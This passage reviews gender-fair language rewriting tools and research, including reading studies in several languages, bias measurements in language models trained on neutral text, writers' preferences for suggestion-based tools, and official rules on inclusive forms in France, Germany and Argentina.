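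An employer can use a rewriter to hide that an applicant is a woman, but some readers may then assume that she is a man. "He or she" would avoid this in a general job description, but it doesn't suit a text about one known applicant, and it leaves out non-binary people.

### Readability

Critics often say that gender-fair forms make texts harder to read. In German, the complaint concerns the gender star in particular, although Brohmer and colleagues also cite research that found no such problem with alternative forms.

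Readers seem to handle neutral words with little extra effort. Spinelli and colleagues describe a French experiment in which participants judged whether a person with a male or female first name could belong to a group. Participants took about as long with neutral nouns as with masculine ones. Swedish readers, unlike language models, had no trouble with the pronoun *hen* in a study cited in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*.

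The evidence on forms with special signs is less direct. In both French reading studies, participants took about as long to judge a sentence that followed a raised-dot form as one that followed another form. But the researchers timed only the second sentence, so a reader could have stumbled over *un·e* in the first and recovered before the timing began. Results from two short sentences are also weak evidence about reading a contract with hundreds of such forms, or about readers with dyslexia.

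Readers of the raised-dot form *les voisin·es* were slower to accept "several of the men" than "several of the women". A rewriter that uses the raised dot may therefore mislead some readers about the gender makeup of a mixed group, though less than the generic masculine does.

Neutral wording has costs of its own, such as longer sentences in Italian and ambiguous pronouns in English.

### Training models on neutral text

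Researchers also use rewriters to prepare training text, hoping that a model trained on "firefighter" and "they" will rely less on stereotypes. Bartl and Leavy tested this in 2024 on three small models: GPT-2, RoBERTa and PHI-1.5. They took about 514,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks) of web text, news and Wikipedia, replaced the gendered nouns with their own word list, and changed the pronouns with Vanmassenhove and colleagues' rewriter. They then trained each model further on the result and measured bias in three ways:

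- CrowS-Pairs contains 262 pairs of sentences about gender, such as "Women don't know how to drive" and a version about men. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype, so 50 is ideal.
- RedditBias compares how unexpected a model finds stereotyped sentences from Reddit with "mom" or with "dad". A score below zero counts as stereotyping.
- HONEST counts how often a model completes a sentence like "The sister should work as a" with a hurtful word.

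The table shows the scores before training and after three passes through the neutral text.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs | RedditBias | HONEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56.9 → 54.2 | −1.28 → −1.54 | 14.0% → 12.4% |
| PHI-1.5 | 55.7 → 51.9 | −1.83 → −2.71 | 7.9% → 9.3% |
| RoBERTa | 60.2 → 49.0 | −0.50 → 0.22 | 3.5% → 2.8% |

RoBERTa improved on all three measures. PHI-1.5, the newest of the models, improved on CrowS-Pairs but got worse on the other two. Some of the improvements were tiny. GPT-2's gain on CrowS-Pairs was only seven sentence pairs, which could be chance.

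The results depend heavily on the length of training. After one pass through the same text, RoBERTa's RedditBias score was −2.62, far worse than before training, but after three passes it was better than before. The study also has no comparison model trained on the original, gendered text, so some of the changes may come from the extra training on news and Wikipedia rather than from the change in pronouns. Bartl and Leavy treat the scores as a tendency, partly because other researchers have found faults in CrowS-Pairs.

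Neutral text works better for fixing a narrow problem. Lund and colleagues trained their correction system on sentences with singular they, and it learned to stop treating the pronoun as an error. Wróblewska and Żuk trained a Polish model to write many more gender-fair forms, but they measured the words it produced, and a model can use the right forms while still associating engineers with men.

### What models infer from neutral nouns

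*Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* tested this kind of association in 2025 with sentences like those in the French experiment. The researchers gave a model the text "The athletes were waiting on the steps. It was obvious that some of the" and compared the probabilities of "men", "women" and "people" as the next word.

The largest English model in the test was Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion parameters. After a neutral noun, it gave "men" three times the probability of "women". In the singular, it gave "they" about an eighth of the probability of "he". Most of the other English models showed similar patterns.

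The bias was stronger in German. Leo Mistral 7B always gave *Männer* ("men") the highest probability, even after a feminine noun such as *Tierärztinnen* ("female vets"). Paired forms raised the probability of both "women" and "persons". Of these forms, the gender star raised "women" the most. Paired forms weakened the male bias, as they do with human readers, but in the model they came nowhere near removing it. The bias was weaker when the model continued the sentences freely, perhaps because the model often just repeated the noun it had read.

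Models also seldom produce such forms on their own. *Man Made Language Models?* found very few inclusive markers in the answers of the models it tested, though Llama 3 8B produced slightly more than the others. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of AI-written animal stories, cites evidence that text can appear neutral without representing genders equally. It also cites a finding that models' explanations of their revisions present inclusive wording as mainly for women or trans people rather than as a default for everyone.

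### What writers want from a tool

A writing tool can mark gendered wording, suggest an alternative or replace the wording automatically. Diesner-Mayer and Seidel's German web application does the first two. Google Docs introduced suggestions for inclusive wording, and Piergentili reports that many users objected to them as unnecessary or too broad. These users could ignore the suggestions, so leaving the decision to the writer isn't enough to make a tool welcome.

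Piergentili asked a manager, a developer and a content designer at Piazza Copernico, the Italian e-learning company that took part in the rewriting experiments, what they would want from a rewriting tool. Each answered separately in writing. All three wanted the tool to mark problems and suggest alternatives, and none wanted it to change text automatically.

Their reasons differed. The developer thought that marking alone would not help people who don't know the guidelines, and that automatic changes would feel invasive. He or she therefore wanted the tool to explain why a phrase may be a problem, so that users could learn from it and would not have to trust it blindly. The content designer compared the ideal tool to driver assistance, which helps without taking control. The manager wanted to agree the rules with the diversity offices of the company and its clients, because clients may have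 their own guidelines.

They also chose benefits and risks from a list. Nobody chose saving time as a benefit, though it is an obvious reason to automate a task. The manager and the content designer both worried that an inappropriate rewrite could go unnoticed. The risk is real, because some Italian models trained for this company's use case invented content. A tool could reduce this risk by highlighting every change next to the original.

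The manager and the developer also cared about where the model runs. The company uses commercial models for creative projects without sensitive data, so GPT-4.1, the best Italian rewriter in the tests, is unsuitable for its most sensitive texts.

The three people were all at one company that already had guidelines on inclusive writing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than Piergentili suggests by calling it "robust guidance" for design. But their preference makes sense, because even the best Italian rewriter leaves gendered wording in about one sentence in ten, and a writer who reviews each suggestion can catch such failures.

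### The dispute over inclusive forms

Supporters argue that masculine wording affects people's choices as well as their mental images. Brohmer and colleagues describe a study of female students in the United States. Those who read a job advertisement with only male pronouns expected to belong less and felt less motivated to pursue the job than those who read an inclusive version. In another study, girls showed less interest in typically male jobs when the job titles used the generic masculine than when they used paired forms.

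In the experiments, readers think of women less often with the generic masculine than with any alternative, even though many writers intend it to cover everyone. Opponents argue that the form is already neutral by convention, but that convention doesn't determine what readers understand. Their better argument is that the effect is small. In the German replication, neutral wording brought only 19% more women to mind, so much of the imbalance must come from beliefs about the professions and not from the masculine form.

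Paired forms can also have unwanted effects. The editorial *Language, Cognition, and Gender* summarises a study in which naming women and men together made women more visible in an occupation but lowered estimates of its salary. This happened only in professions where women are the majority.

Other objections concern grammar and the feeling that someone is imposing a new way of writing. France's education minister said in 2017 that gender-fair language "added a complexity that is not needed" and would harm equality. Participants in a survey in Piergentili's thesis accepted neutral wording more readily in formal texts than in informal ones.

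According to *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns*, a 2025 review, earlier reforms mainly tried to reduce the dominance of masculine forms. In languages with gendered nouns, reformers did this by adding feminine forms, which still leaves non-binary people out. Neutral words include non-binary people without specifically mentioning them, while the gender star and new endings make them visible.

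Their preferences also vary, as the split between *hen* and *die* in Dutch shows, so no default can suit everyone.

### Official rules and the default setting

Public bodies disagree about these forms, sometimes within one country. The French High Council for Equality has promoted raised-dot forms since 2015. In 2017, after a dispute over a textbook for seven-year-olds, the prime minister issued a circular that limits gender-fair language in administration and teaching. *Do Anti-Egalitarians Report Increased Support for People with Language Difficulties* adds that French deputies examined a ban in February 2024. A French rewriter for schools or public offices should therefore use ordinary neutral words by default, with raised-dot forms turned off.

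German-speaking countries have no common rule for gender-inclusive language. Brohmer and colleagues report that the Council for German Orthography considers the capital I a departure from the spelling norm, though not "wrong" in itself. The Swiss Federal Chancellery and an Austrian ministry have published guides to gender-inclusive language, but in 2024 Bavaria banned the gender star and similar signs in its schools, universities and public offices. A German rewriter therefore needs a setting for each institution. Neutral nouns and full pairs are the safest default because they use only standard spelling.

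In 2024, Argentina's national government announced a ban on inclusive language in its administration, including new forms such as the ending *-e*. A Spanish rewriter for government offices there should not produce such endings, even if the same program offers them to private users.
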